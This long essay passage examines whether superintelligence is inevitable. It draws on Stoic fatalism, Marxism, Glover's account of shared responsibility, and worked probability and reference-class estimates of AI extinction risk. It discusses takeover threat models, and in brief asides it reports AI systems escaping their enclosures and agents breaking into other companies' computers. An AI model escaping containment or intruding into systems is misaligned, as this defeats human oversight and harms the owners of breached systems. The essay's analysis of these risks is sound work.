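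People who stand to gain from a prediction may sincerely believe it. Biggs observes that sincere believers make the most convincing advocates. He imagines several homeopaths whose remedies have no effect of their own. The most enthusiastic get the best results because their patients expect to feel better, so they prosper while their cautious colleagues fail. Similarly, investors and talented engineers may prefer founders who are certain that AGI is coming. The leaders of the biggest AI companies would then be sincere believers whether or not the belief was true, so their sincerity is weak evidence for it.

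Once a speaker gives reasons, we can examine those instead of the speaker. Barnett and colleagues work for a company that wants to automate labour, but their comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish would be just as weak if it came from someone with no financial interest in automation. Critics of AI also have books to sell and reputations to protect, and we should judge their arguments in the same way.

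### Choice and candour

In 1998, MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* criticized commentators for writing about technology as if it were a force of nature. It argued that people who ought to decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology will leave the decision to others if they think the future is already settled, and that "if everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, they probably will become so." Its example was refrigerators, which run on electric motors instead of gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades earlier.

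It also quoted a Forbes article on electronic surveillance that concluded "Let the chips fall where they may". In 2016 the European Union instead adopted a strict data protection law. According to Leach, when Meta trained its AI on people's data in 2024, it let users opt out only if they were in the EU and protected by that law. Surveillance has still grown enormously since 1998, so the Forbes writer was right about the trend, but its effect on a particular person depended partly on the laws where she lived.

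Barkett criticizes these visions for crowding out alternatives without offering arguments against them. If people accept AGI as the next stage of history, nobody has to explain why a slower or more public path would be worse. He wants public forums that treat the next steps in AI as choices, and where companies would have to appear as businesses with their own interests.

A forecast of inevitability may still be honest and correct. A doctor who tells a patient that his illness is incurable doesn't take away the patient's freedom, and the patient can plan better if he knows. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, hiding this to keep up morale does the public a disservice. Belief in inevitability also doesn't always make people passive. Biggs notes that Marxists thought revolution was inevitable and concluded that they should bring it about. In January 2026 Amodei called powerful AI probably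 inevitable, and in September he asked for a global slowdown.

This is a good defence of an outside observer, but it works less well for people who can affect the outcome. Blumenthal had only one vote in a hundred, so he could be right that a pause would fail whatever he did. But suppose sixty senators privately wanted a pause, and each would support it publicly only if they expected at least fifty others to. They would be in the same position as the ten firms. If each sincerely predicted that the pause would fail, each would be right, even though together they had the votes to pass it.

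## What should people do if the claim is true?

If AGI or superintelligence is coming, many people would conclude that there is no point in doing anything about it. Philosophers have argued over this kind of reasoning since antiquity, usually with the example of a sick man deciding whether to call a doctor.

### The Lazy Argument

Cicero's *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, sets out the argument that fate makes action pointless. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't in either case. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers named this the Lazy Argument because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything. Cicero adds that the argument can be made without fate, by supposing instead that the statement "you will recover" has always been true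 or always been false.

The argument was a problem for the Stoics, who believed that everything happens by fate. Chrysippus, who became head of their school in 230 BC, gave the best-known reply. None of his books survives, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus*, so we know his reply from later writers such as Cicero. Chrysippus distinguished simple facts from complex ones. His example of a simple fact is that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does. A complex fact involves events that are fated together. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, we cannot say this will happen whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman. Similarly, the wrestler Milo cannot be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent, and a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor.

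The mistake is therefore to move from "you will recover" to "you will recover whatever you do". Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, objected that if every event has earlier causes, all events form one tightly connected web and nothing is in our power. Mariami Shanshashvili quotes a similar objection from the scholar Keith Seddon, that if the recovery was fated, so was the call to the doctor. These are serious objections to the Stoic account of freedom, but they don't show that the doctor makes no difference, as the Lazy Argument concludes, because medicine works just as well when the patient was fated to ask for it.

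"AI is coming anyway" can have either meaning. It can mean only that AI will come, and then its arrival may be a complex fact, fated together with engineers' work, investors' money and governments' consent. It can also mean that AI would come even if all these people stopped, which would make its arrival a simple fact, or what earlier sections called practically inevitable. AI may come whatever one programmer does and still depend on what all the companies and governments do together.

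Optimists can be lazy in the same way. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will turn out well may see no need for safety research, even if the good outcome depends on that research.

Chrysippus's example of a simple fact is also less simple than he thought. Socrates was bound to die eventually, but when he died depended on people's choices. He died in 399 BC because an Athenian court condemned him and, according to Plato, he refused his friends' offer to help him escape.

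### Working for an inevitable cause

Drago is suspicious of people who recruit for a cause they call inevitable, since an inevitable cause would need no help. Marx presented the workers' revolution as a law of history, but he wrote a pamphlet to help start one. Calvin kept preaching even though he taught that God had already decided who would be saved. Mechanize is looking for engineers while calling full automation inevitable. Drago thinks all of them behaved as if they were wrong. The Marxist John Molyneux also asks why anyone needs to fight for socialism if Marx proved that it is inevitable.

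The philosopher G. A. Cohen, quoted in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022), wrote that in so far as the revolution is inevitable, it is inevitable because of what rational people are bound to do, not in spite of what people do. In Chrysippus's terms, the revolution and the workers' struggle are fated together. Cohen's lecture *Equality* adds that classical Marxists thought equality was bound to come, but not that its date or how painful it would be to reach was fixed, so they still had plenty to do. His lecture *Hegel in Marx* says they saw the revolutionary as a midwife, who does not decide whether there will be a baby but can make the birth shorter and less painful.

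Drago's charge therefore fails as a point of logic. Calvin could say that God uses preaching to bring the chosen to faith. Barnett and colleagues say in the Mechanize essay that people can choose only whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. A company that wants to profit from an inevitable product has an ordinary reason to hire people who can build it sooner.

Cohen's first answer explains why the workers as a group have to act, but not why any one of them should risk prison for a revolution that would succeed without her. She needs another reason, such as bringing it about sooner or doing her fair share. Similarly, if a recruiter tells an engineer that his work will speed up automation, she is telling him that he makes a difference. She can't then assure him that he has no responsibility for the result because it would have been the same without him. Drago is right to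 object when people make both claims.

Cohen's answer also weakens the claim of inevitability. If an outcome will happen only because people will choose it, they still have to choose it, and may find reasons not to. Left Voice, a Marxist publication, calls Cohen's view fatalist because he thought socialism would become the only rational choice. But by the time of his lectures, Cohen thought history had refuted the predictions behind this confidence. Marxists had expected the working class to become the immense majority and technology to produce such abundance that nobody would go short. Instead, the working class divided and shrank, and the Earth's limited resources constrained growth.

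### From "eventually" to "now"

People who believe superintelligence is inevitable often draw conclusions that would not follow even if they were right. Borretti grants that humans may well not be the dominant intelligence in the universe a million years from now, but says this is no reason to build superintelligence today. He compares that reasoning to saying "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?"

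Anyone who wants to hurry needs a reason to prefer an earlier date. Andreessen has one, since he thinks AI will save lives, but his reason would be just as good if AI were not inevitable. There can also be good reasons to prefer a later date. Suppose that a superintelligence built today would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would cut the remaining risk by a tenth. After five years the risk would be about 12 per cent, so the delay would be very valuable even though the superintelligence would still arrive. But delay could do harm if only the most careful company waited and a reckless one overtook it.

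Borretti thinks that treating superintelligence as certain distorts people's choices. An executive who is sure it is coming soon concludes that his company must build it first, even though its systems keep escaping from their enclosures. A national security official sees only a race with China. Many safety researchers look for a way to make superintelligence go well and don't ask what they should do if there isn't one. Borretti admits that this search may be rational for someone who believes the premise, because even a very unlikely solution is worth looking for if the alternative is certain death. But he objects that they have not established the premise.

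### From "inevitable" to "good"

In August 1964 Cohen visited his uncle Norman, who was editing an international communist journal in Prague, and asked him how communist politics related to justice. His uncle replied that he wasn't interested in morals and was fighting for his class. Cohen thinks this answer was faithful to classical Marxism. Marxists believed that equality was inevitable and right, and they thought it a waste of time to work out why it was right when it was coming anyway. When the predictions failed, people who still wanted equality had to find arguments for it that earlier Marxists had neglected.

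The same confidence made Marxists careless about planning a socialist society. Revolutionaries who saw themselves as midwives delivering that society had little reason to design it. Cohen calls this inattention criminal. He thinks socialists need plans so that they know what to do with power and can persuade people who are reasonably attached to the society they know. People who are certain that superintelligence is coming could make the same mistake if they leave the machines to work out the details of a good future.

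We also can't use an appeal to destiny to decide which future to welcome. Borretti points out that the trends people cite as evidence that humanity is destined to build superintelligence are equally good evidence that it is destined to upload its minds or enhance its bodies.

Besides claiming that full automation is inevitable, Barnett and colleagues argue that it is desirable, which is a hard case to make. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, guessed that human wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize expects people to live well anyway, on investments, government payments and charity. Drago replies that this would leave most of humanity dependent on the generosity of a few very powerful people. This dispute is about what would happen after automation,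 so proving that automation is inevitable would not settle it.

### From "someone else would do it" to "I am not responsible"

Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, is said to have whipped a slave for stealing. When the slave protested that he was fated to steal, Zeno answered that he was fated to be beaten too. *CLAS 196/PHIL 196*, a set of course notes from the University of Vermont, suggests that Zeno may have meant this as more than a joke. If fate excuses a thief, it also excuses the person who punishes him. Likewise, if an AI company says that competition forced it to build a dangerous system, a government can say that voters forced it to shut the company down.

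Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, took the excuse more seriously in a 1953 lecture at the London School of Economics, which became his essay *Historical Inevitability*. Socialist Studies' piece of the same name treats the essay as an attack on Marx's supposed determinism. Berlin argued that if everything people did were determined, ordinary praise and blame would make no sense. He did not claim to have disproved determinism, but he thought hardly anyone really thinks or speaks as if it were true. He also thought that people blame vast impersonal forces to escape responsibility for their own acts.

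Many philosophers think people can deserve blame even if determinism is true. According to Cicero, Chrysippus compared a person to a roller, which needs a push to start but then rolls because of its own shape. Similarly, events prompt our choices, but how we respond depends on our own nature.

We can judge the excuse that AI is inevitable without deciding between Berlin and Chrysippus. Even if somebody is certain to build AGI, no particular person has to be certain to help, just as a lottery can be certain to have a winner without any particular ticket being certain to win. And unlike a lottery winner, who doesn't choose to win, an engineer chooses to take the job. Drago compares "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders".

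The engineer might reply that his choice makes no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reply in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has plainly done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still go hungry, but each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody because no villager would notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that a person who contributes to a large harm is responsible for a share of it, even if nobody could notice that share.

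Suppose that 5,000 researchers together bring superintelligence forward by five years. Each has brought it forward by about nine hours on average, which sounds trivial. But if every year of delay would have lowered the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the five years cost 40 million lives on average, and each researcher's share is 8,000. (This leaves out any lives that an earlier superintelligence would save.)

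The excuse that someone else would do it is stronger. If a bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans unless another bandit takes his place. Glover accepted that such cases can occur, but he thought people often overlook indirect effects, such as the example they set for others. The replacement may also be slower or less able. Drago says Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, and reportedly added 500 million when he refused. A company would not pay that for someone it could easily replace. Most engineers are easier to replace, and for them the excuse may be largely true.

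Even if the claim is true and refusing to build AI wouldn't prevent it, that doesn't show that the engineers who build it are blameless. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but we blame both. An engineer may need a better defence, for example that he makes the system safer than his replacement would.

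### What stays open

Even if AGI were certain to arrive, people could still influence when it arrived, who built it and on what terms, and which other technologies existed by then. Its owner might be one company, several governments or a large part of the public. Laws could determine who may inspect it, who can switch it off, and who receives the income it produces.

Borretti doubts that good terms would last. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he expects a government that no longer needs its people's work to care less about them, and he thinks it could eventually stop supporting them, even if the law required it to continue. If he is right, people would have to secure their position while employers still need them, and owning some of the machines would protect them much better than a promise of future payments. Drago is less pessimistic but also thinks timing matters, because companies have most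 reason to develop tools that help workers while workers still have wages to spend on them.

People can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He called this differential technological development. It is compatible with his completion conjecture, which does not fix the order.

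Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in fourteen, and that each year between the two carries a 3 per cent risk of disaster. The total risk over the four years is about 11 per cent. If people bring the defence forward by two years and delay the dangerous technology by one, both still arrive, but only one unprotected year remains and the risk falls to 3 per cent.

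Drago gives the example of computer security, where methods of attack need not come before methods of defence. He also cites the American Moon landings, for which the government developed technology long before any market would have paid for it. The landings also gave the makers of integrated circuits an early customer. For AI he recommends, among other things, personal systems that each serve one individual. Each system would learn what its user knows and use that knowledge to help her compete with full automation.

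Drago admits that this approach is difficult because it requires money, talent and a clear idea of the coming danger. It is also often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A program that finds weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who break in. A tool that helps an accountant may make her easier to replace by recording how she works. If Barnett and colleagues are right that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people do, there may be little room for change, though "roughly" could easily cover the three years in the example above.

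### Deciding under doubt

So far this section has assumed that the claim is true, but people can also think it is only probably true. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing can prevent superintelligence, and that in the remaining 10 per cent of cases a campaign would raise the chance of preventing it by 2 percentage points. Overall, the campaign raises the chance of prevention by 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 percentage points.

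That is about as small as the chance that an American home will have a reported fire in a given year, and most owners insure against fire. Whether the campaign is worth its cost depends on the stakes. If superintelligence would carry a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, the campaign would lower the risk of extinction by 0.04 percentage points. In a world of 8 billion people, that would save 3.2 million lives on average. If the campaign cost $10 billion, it would spend about $3,000 per life saved, whereas American transport regulators value preventing a death at more than $13 million.

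This calculation leaves out the benefits of superintelligence, which the world would lose if the campaign succeeded. Someone who expects those benefits to be enormous and the risk to be tiny could reasonably oppose the campaign even if it were free.

It also leaves out the campaign's effects in the other 90 per cent of cases, where superintelligence arrives anyway. Those effects can matter more than the chance of prevention.

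| Effect on the risk if superintelligence can't be prevented | Overall change in the risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Falls from 20% to 19.9% | −0.13 percentage points |
| Stays at 20% | −0.04 percentage points |
| Rises from 20% to 20.1% | +0.05 percentage points |

A campaign for international inspection of data centres might do some good even if it failed to stop superintelligence, because it could leave behind trained inspectors and some trust between governments. A ban in a single country might make things worse if it drove the best researchers to a less careful country. So someone who thinks prevention is unlikely to work should look for efforts that would help even if prevention failed.

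The campaign's value as prevention is proportional to the chance that superintelligence can be prevented. If the chance that nothing can prevent it were 99 per cent instead of 90, the campaign would raise the chance of prevention by only 0.02 percentage points, and at 100 per cent the campaign would have no effect on that chance. The record of earlier refusals is too mixed to give an exact figure, but it does not justify 100 per cent.

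## How can the possibility be taken seriously without being endorsed?

Calculations like these need a probability, and many people who have followed the arguments still don't have one. They are not convinced that superintelligence is coming, or that it isn't. They can choose a probability near 50%, keep a range of probabilities, or suspend judgement.

### Three ways of being unsure

In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) reports that Hinton told Mallaby he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 50 per cent "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". This is a bad way to express ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about when superintelligence will arrive might, on the same grounds, give it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. Together these figures imply that it can't arrive between 2035 and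 2040, which someone who knows nothing about the timing has no basis for claiming.

A middling probability is reasonable when evidence supports it, and people can act on it as they would on any other probability. A government that really faced a 50 per cent chance of extinction should spend enormous sums to lower it. But if "50 per cent" only means "no idea", the government would be spending that money because of a number that no evidence supports.

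People can also take a middle position because of false balance, which means giving two sides equal weight just because there are two of them. British newspapers did this for years with the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, although the evidence was heavily against it. Similarly, a reader who hears one person call superintelligence certain and another call it impossible may settle on a probability of 50 per cent, even if both gave bad arguments.

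A range of probabilities reflects ignorance better than a single figure, and it still settles many decisions. Suppose a city thinks there is a 5 to 40 per cent chance that attackers using AI will shut down its water supply within ten years, at a cost of $1 billion. A backup system that would prevent the loss is worth buying for $20 million if the chance is above 2 per cent, so the city should buy it. The city should not pay $500 million, because that price is justified only if the chance is above 50 per cent. At $200 million the break-even chance is 20 per cent, which is inside the range, so the city has to decide whether it would rather risk overspending or being unprepared.

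In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommend "low-regret" preparations for slowing automated AI research, meaning steps that would have few downsides if the danger proved exaggerated. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly asks that any plan for AI not fail if superintelligence arrives in 2027 or if it takes longer.

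Probability ranges are unhelpful when they are too wide or used too flexibly. A range from 0 to 100 per cent gives no guidance. An official who quotes the top of a range when asking for money and the bottom when opposing a regulation is using it to justify what he already wanted.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a single probability, rather than a range, for its arrival by each of three dates: 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. The remaining 25 per cent covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never comes. He keeps it partly in case he is fundamentally wrong about everything, and partly because some smart people think AI will develop like earlier technologies.

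In an influential 2013 account, the philosopher Jane Friedman argued that suspending judgement is more than lacking a belief. A person who has never heard of superintelligence has no belief about it, but she hasn't suspended judgement either. To do that, she has to consider the question and treat it as open.

Friedman also denies that suspending judgement on a claim is the same as giving it a middling probability. Suppose someone has no evidence on five unrelated yes-or-no questions and suspends judgement on each. She can also suspend judgement on whether the answer to all five is yes. But if suspending judgement meant assigning a probability of 50 per cent, she would have to give that combination about 3 per cent (0.5^5), which is close to disbelief.

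Friedman argued in a 2017 paper that anyone who suspends judgement on a question is in some sense still looking for the answer. Critics object that people can suspend judgement on whether the number of stars is even without trying to find out. Her account may be too demanding in general, but it suggests a good test for public officials. A minister who says it is too early to judge AI should be able to say what evidence would settle the matter and who is collecting it.

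People who suspend judgement can still take reversible steps and pay for better evidence, but they can't avoid choosing what to do in the meantime. If a government postpones deciding whether to limit AI training, the training continues. Companies have exploited such delays before. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product", because doubt about the link between smoking and cancer delayed regulation.

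People can also suspend judgement on one question while being confident about a related one. Garton Ash writes that he has no idea how likely extinction is, but is sure that the chance of some AI disaster is over 90 per cent. In *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026), the writer Erik Hoel says political inaction was justifiable while nobody knew whether claims about AI's abilities would prove true. His doubt ended in the summer of 2026, when AI solved famous problems in mathematics and agents broke into other companies' computers, and he concluded that voters had to take control from the AI companies. Those events settle whether AI is capable enough to do damage, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it will take over.

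### Possible, expected and wanted

We can think an outcome is possible as long as nothing we know rules it out. Expecting it means thinking it more likely than not, and wanting it is separate from both. For example, a homeowner who buys fire insurance thinks a fire is possible but doesn't expect or want one.

People who discuss AI often mix these up. The economist and blogger Noah Smith (not the Smith who wrote with Landgrebe) wrote in his introduction to Fist and Khan's article that he loves AI but sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two by designing viruses. Some people who build AI seem to expect a future they don't want. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who told a reporter that some of them would like an outside force to stop them but feel they can't stop on their own.

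A person can study how succession by machines might happen, and give it a 30 per cent chance, without approving of it. When people confuse studying, predicting and approving, politicians who dislike the idea may refuse to plan for a world run by machines, because planning may seem like support. Others move from expecting such a future to accepting it, and then to helping bring it about.

### Beings that nobody can judge in advance

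People can want or fear a post-human future only if they have some idea of what it would be like, and the philosopher David Roden doubts that they can have one. He uses "Wide Human" for the system made up of people and the tools, animals and institutions that depend on them. On his disconnection thesis, a being is posthuman if it now acts outside this system but either it or its ancestors came from there. He compares such beings to feral animals.

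Roden's definition of the posthuman depends on independence, not intelligence. A superintelligence that only followed its owners' instructions would still be part of Wide Human, while a much less capable machine would be posthuman if it found its own energy, repaired itself and pursued purposes nobody had given it. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) argues that the difference between humans and posthumans arises when particular beings break away, so nobody can work out beforehand what that difference will be.

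In his 2014 book *Posthuman Life*, Roden argues that nothing limits in advance how strange a posthuman mind could be. Many philosophers since Kant have thought that any being able to think and act in our world would have to share some basic features with us. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book describes how Roden examines and rejects these supposed limits. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks the self is a model the brain constructs. If so, there might be beings that have experiences but no self.

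This is a problem for ethics, because most ethical theories are about persons. Kantians ask people to respect one another's autonomy, and liberals want each person to be free to live as she chooses. Neither theory is much help with a being that has no self. Roden (2011) calls the result a paradox of "accounting and discounting", because our theories can't account for values beyond their scope, yet we still have a duty to consider them. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, are usually more confident. Danaher, discussing Roden for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, cites David Pearce's hope for "three supers", which include super-longevity. Roden's argument implies that Pearce can't know whether his successors would value any of them.

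Roden considers an objection based on the work of Donald Davidson, who thought that if we could never interpret anything a creature did, we would have no reason to say it was thinking. So any mind we could recognise must be largely intelligible to us. This limits which beings we could call minds, but a machine that nobody could interpret might still exist and harm us, for example by taking over farmland.

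The more serious objection for governments is that Roden leaves them without guidance. They have to decide whether to allow research that might lead to posthumans, and he says nobody can yet evaluate the result. In the 2013 paper, he responds that posthumans could come from our own technology, so we have an interest in knowing what they would be like. He argues that we can only find out by seeing some, so we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them.

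Roden's suggestion is alarming as policy. Doctors who can't predict a drug's effects start with small doses and stop if patients get worse, but a being that acts outside human control can't be recalled. The suggestion is safer if people change themselves gradually and report on each step. However, someone who still reports to a laboratory has not disconnected, so these experiments would stop just before the point he wants to learn about.

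Governments also have more guidance than the objection suggests, because they can judge what happens to existing people. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, compares people asking about superintelligence to ants asking, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. The ants couldn't have known about cities or physics, but a flattened anthill would be bad for them whatever humans were like. A parliament likewise doesn't have to understand posthuman lives to object to a project that might kill its citizens or remove their say over the future.

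### What should AI be compared with?

People who can't calculate a probability directly often look at how similar cases turned out. This is difficult with AI because it resembles several kinds of things with very different histories.

A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how much the choice matters. If something has happened in s out of n similar cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next one at

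(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The table uses round numbers to estimate the chance that AI will destroy or displace humanity.

| Comparison class | Record | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 technologies that changed whole economies, from farming to the internet | None destroyed or displaced humanity | 4% | None of them could make plans |
| 200 prophecies of the end of the world | None came true | 0.5% | Nobody would have survived to record a success |
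| 4 other kinds of human alive 70,000 years ago, including Neanderthals | All died out after *Homo sapiens* spread | 83% | It counts one arrival four times |

Each class is also less uniform than it looks. Past technologies seem reassuring because people remained in charge of them, but The Spectator Australia points out that cars replaced horses, and treats the human brain as another technology that something better could replace. The history of technology is less comforting if we compare ourselves to the horses rather than the drivers. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

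The comparison with prophecies gives the lowest estimate. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising environmental alarm, sees similar habits in talk of AI catastrophe. They found that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit, and they recommend examining each path to disaster instead of quoting a probability. That is good advice, but the failures of past prophets are only evidence about how reliable prophets are, and can't show that a particular mechanism is harmless. Ehrlich's mistake is not evidence about whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

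The species class gives a high figure because it includes only our closest rivals. Among all mammals, fewer than 2 per cent of species have died out since 1500, although humans are far more intelligent than any of them. But survival is not very comforting if the question is who controls the future, since chimpanzees survive and have no say in what happens to their forests.

Someone could combine the classes by weighting them. With 45 per cent for technologies, 45 for prophecies and 10 for species, the combined estimate is about 10 per cent, and more than 8 of those 10 points come from the species class. Raising the species weight to 30 per cent and giving the others 35 each increases the estimate to about 27 per cent. So two people who disagree about the risk may be disagreeing about how closely AI resembles a new species. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*,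 complaining that utopians and pessimists both treat AI as if it were a separate species.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) begins by arguing that crazy things rarely happen, so a claim that the largest and fastest transformation in history will come within a few years needs very good evidence. He thinks this is a reason for scepticism, but he notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI achieved in July of that year.

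An event given a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one such event doesn't discredit the forecasters. But if another forecaster had given the same event 25 per cent, its occurrence would favour her view of AI over theirs by about 11 to 1. Williams concludes that the best sceptical arguments challenge the speed and scale of what AI enthusiasts predict, but not the direction. He adds that none of these arguments is conclusive, so when societies make decisions, sceptics should allow for being wrong.

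### When experts disagree

A layperson can't check most of this evidence and has to rely on experts, who disagree. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (September 2026), Noah Smith recalls that Grace and colleagues' survey also asked AI researchers about human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The median answer was 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording, while the average was between 15 and 20 per cent. A gap like this appears when a minority gives very high figures. If nine people say 5 per cent and one says 95, the median is 5 and the average is 14. The two figures are equally correct, but quoting only one hides either the typical answer or the extreme ones.

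There is no neutral way to combine experts' opinions into one figure, and the result may be a figure that none of them believes. Suppose one expert says 90 per cent and another says 1 per cent. Their average is about 46 per cent. Converting the probabilities to odds and taking the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer, gives about 23 per cent.

Experts also influence one another's estimates. *The Problem*, a statement from MIRI (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), quotes Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes him as saying that he actually thinks the risk is above 50 per cent. Hinton has explained that his lower public estimates allow for the views of colleagues who worry less. A reader who averages his public figure with those colleagues' figures therefore counts their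 views twice.

Many people can change their minds because of the same evidence. Mowshowitz reports that METR's findings about Anthropic led many people to expect superintelligence sooner. If ten forecasters chose earlier dates because they had all read the same report, their agreement gives a layperson only one report's worth of evidence.

A layperson should also respond to disagreement differently depending on the subject. AI researchers know far more than she does about chips and algorithms, but they have no special authority on the historical questions behind much of the dispute. Fisher and Severini criticise the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, for presenting the AI Extinction Statement of May 2023, within two weeks of its release, as the uniform view of experts. Presenting one side of a real disagreement as a consensus is the opposite mistake to false balance.

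Expert disagreement should move a layperson well away from certainty in either direction, but it gives her little reason to favour any exact figure. If many well-informed people think superintelligence could end in disaster and many others don't, she would need an unusually good reason to put the risk at zero or at 100 per cent. Between those extremes, she can learn more from comparing experts' reasons and past predictions than from averaging their estimates. She doesn't always need a precise figure, because some precautions would be worthwhile whether the risk is 5 per cent or 20.

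### Two claims and the same questions

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) argues that people who worry about AI safety spend too much time on whether machines will soon improve themselves explosively. Noah Smith published the essay on 20 November 2026, and it has also appeared as *Godlike AI is coming, whether we pace the frontier or not*. Smith does not oppose AI, nor does he reject every attempt to slow it down. The table compares his claims with those of Bensinger and colleagues, who are doomers.

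| Question | Smith | Bensinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | An intelligence explosion, if one is possible, and AI that is superhuman in most fields even if it isn't | Human extinction |
| By when? | Within our lifetimes for godlike AI; 2028 and 2032 only as examples for an explosion | No date for extinction; AI smarter than people perhaps within a year or two of 2025, and probably within two decades |
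| On what condition? | Nobody stops AI progress completely | Researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods |
| What is the evidence? | Steady gains on a capability index, recent mathematics, and competition | AI's record of overtaking people, arguments about its goals, and warnings from experts |
| What follows for policy? | Slowing AI can't deal with an intelligence explosion | Governments should respond aggressively |

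Smith's claim that an intelligence explosion will happen if it is possible is almost impossible to refute, because if none ever came, he could conclude that it had not been possible. He also doubts that anyone could distinguish an explosion from the rapid progress already under way, which makes the claim even harder to test. His prediction that AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years is much easier to test. It would look wrong if capability scores stayed flat for several years, or if robots still couldn't do most physical work decades from now.

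Smith fairly reports the evidence for and against an intelligence explosion. Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas see the diminishing returns that Thorstad described, and Naam adds that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research. Patel, by contrast, thinks AI research is like mathematics, where machines improved suddenly because they could check their answers and practise. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week (the figure is 42 if the person works 40 hours). Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive. Smith says only time will tell which side is right.

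Smith's evidence for steady progress is a capability index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (December 2026) objects, much as Pinker does, to treating intelligence as a single scale. Even if there is such a scale and scores continue to rise, nobody has worked out what score would count as godlike.

His evidence that nobody can stop AI completely is mostly a quotation from Vinge. In 1993 Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because the competitive advantages of automation are so great that any country that banned it would only be letting others get it first. He thought this would be true even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". But in the two-country game described earlier, governments that afraid would each do best to hold back, given some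 trust in the other. Vinge needs to show that frightened governments could never establish that much trust, or could not control their own companies. (His forecast has also been too early so far. *Is This the Singularity?* (October 2026) notes that he expected machines with superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023.)

Smith is right that halving the pace of progress from late 2026 would move an explosion from 2032 to about 2037, but wrong to infer that only a complete halt could prevent one. Progress can continue for ever and stay below a ceiling. If an index rose by 10 points next year and by half as much each year after that, it would never rise by more than 20 points in total. Governments could also let AI improve at medicine or engineering while restricting its use in designing better AI, which an explosion requires. Fist and Khan mean something like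 this by "pacing", since they want the option of slowing progress towards fully automated AI research. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, but it would restrict much less than a halt to all AI progress would.

Smith calls an extra two or five years "small potatoes". He thinks safety research would fall behind immediately in an explosion, however long researchers had prepared. But he accepts that slowing down might help them if progress is steady, and nobody yet knows which kind of progress to expect. If there is a 30 per cent chance of an explosion, and slowing down would be useless in one, then slowing down still has 70 per cent of the value it would have if steady progress were certain. Smith also argues that steady progress may be just as dangerous as an explosion, which is another reason to slow it down. He may be right that people argue too much about explosions, but his essay gives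 little reason to abandon pacing.

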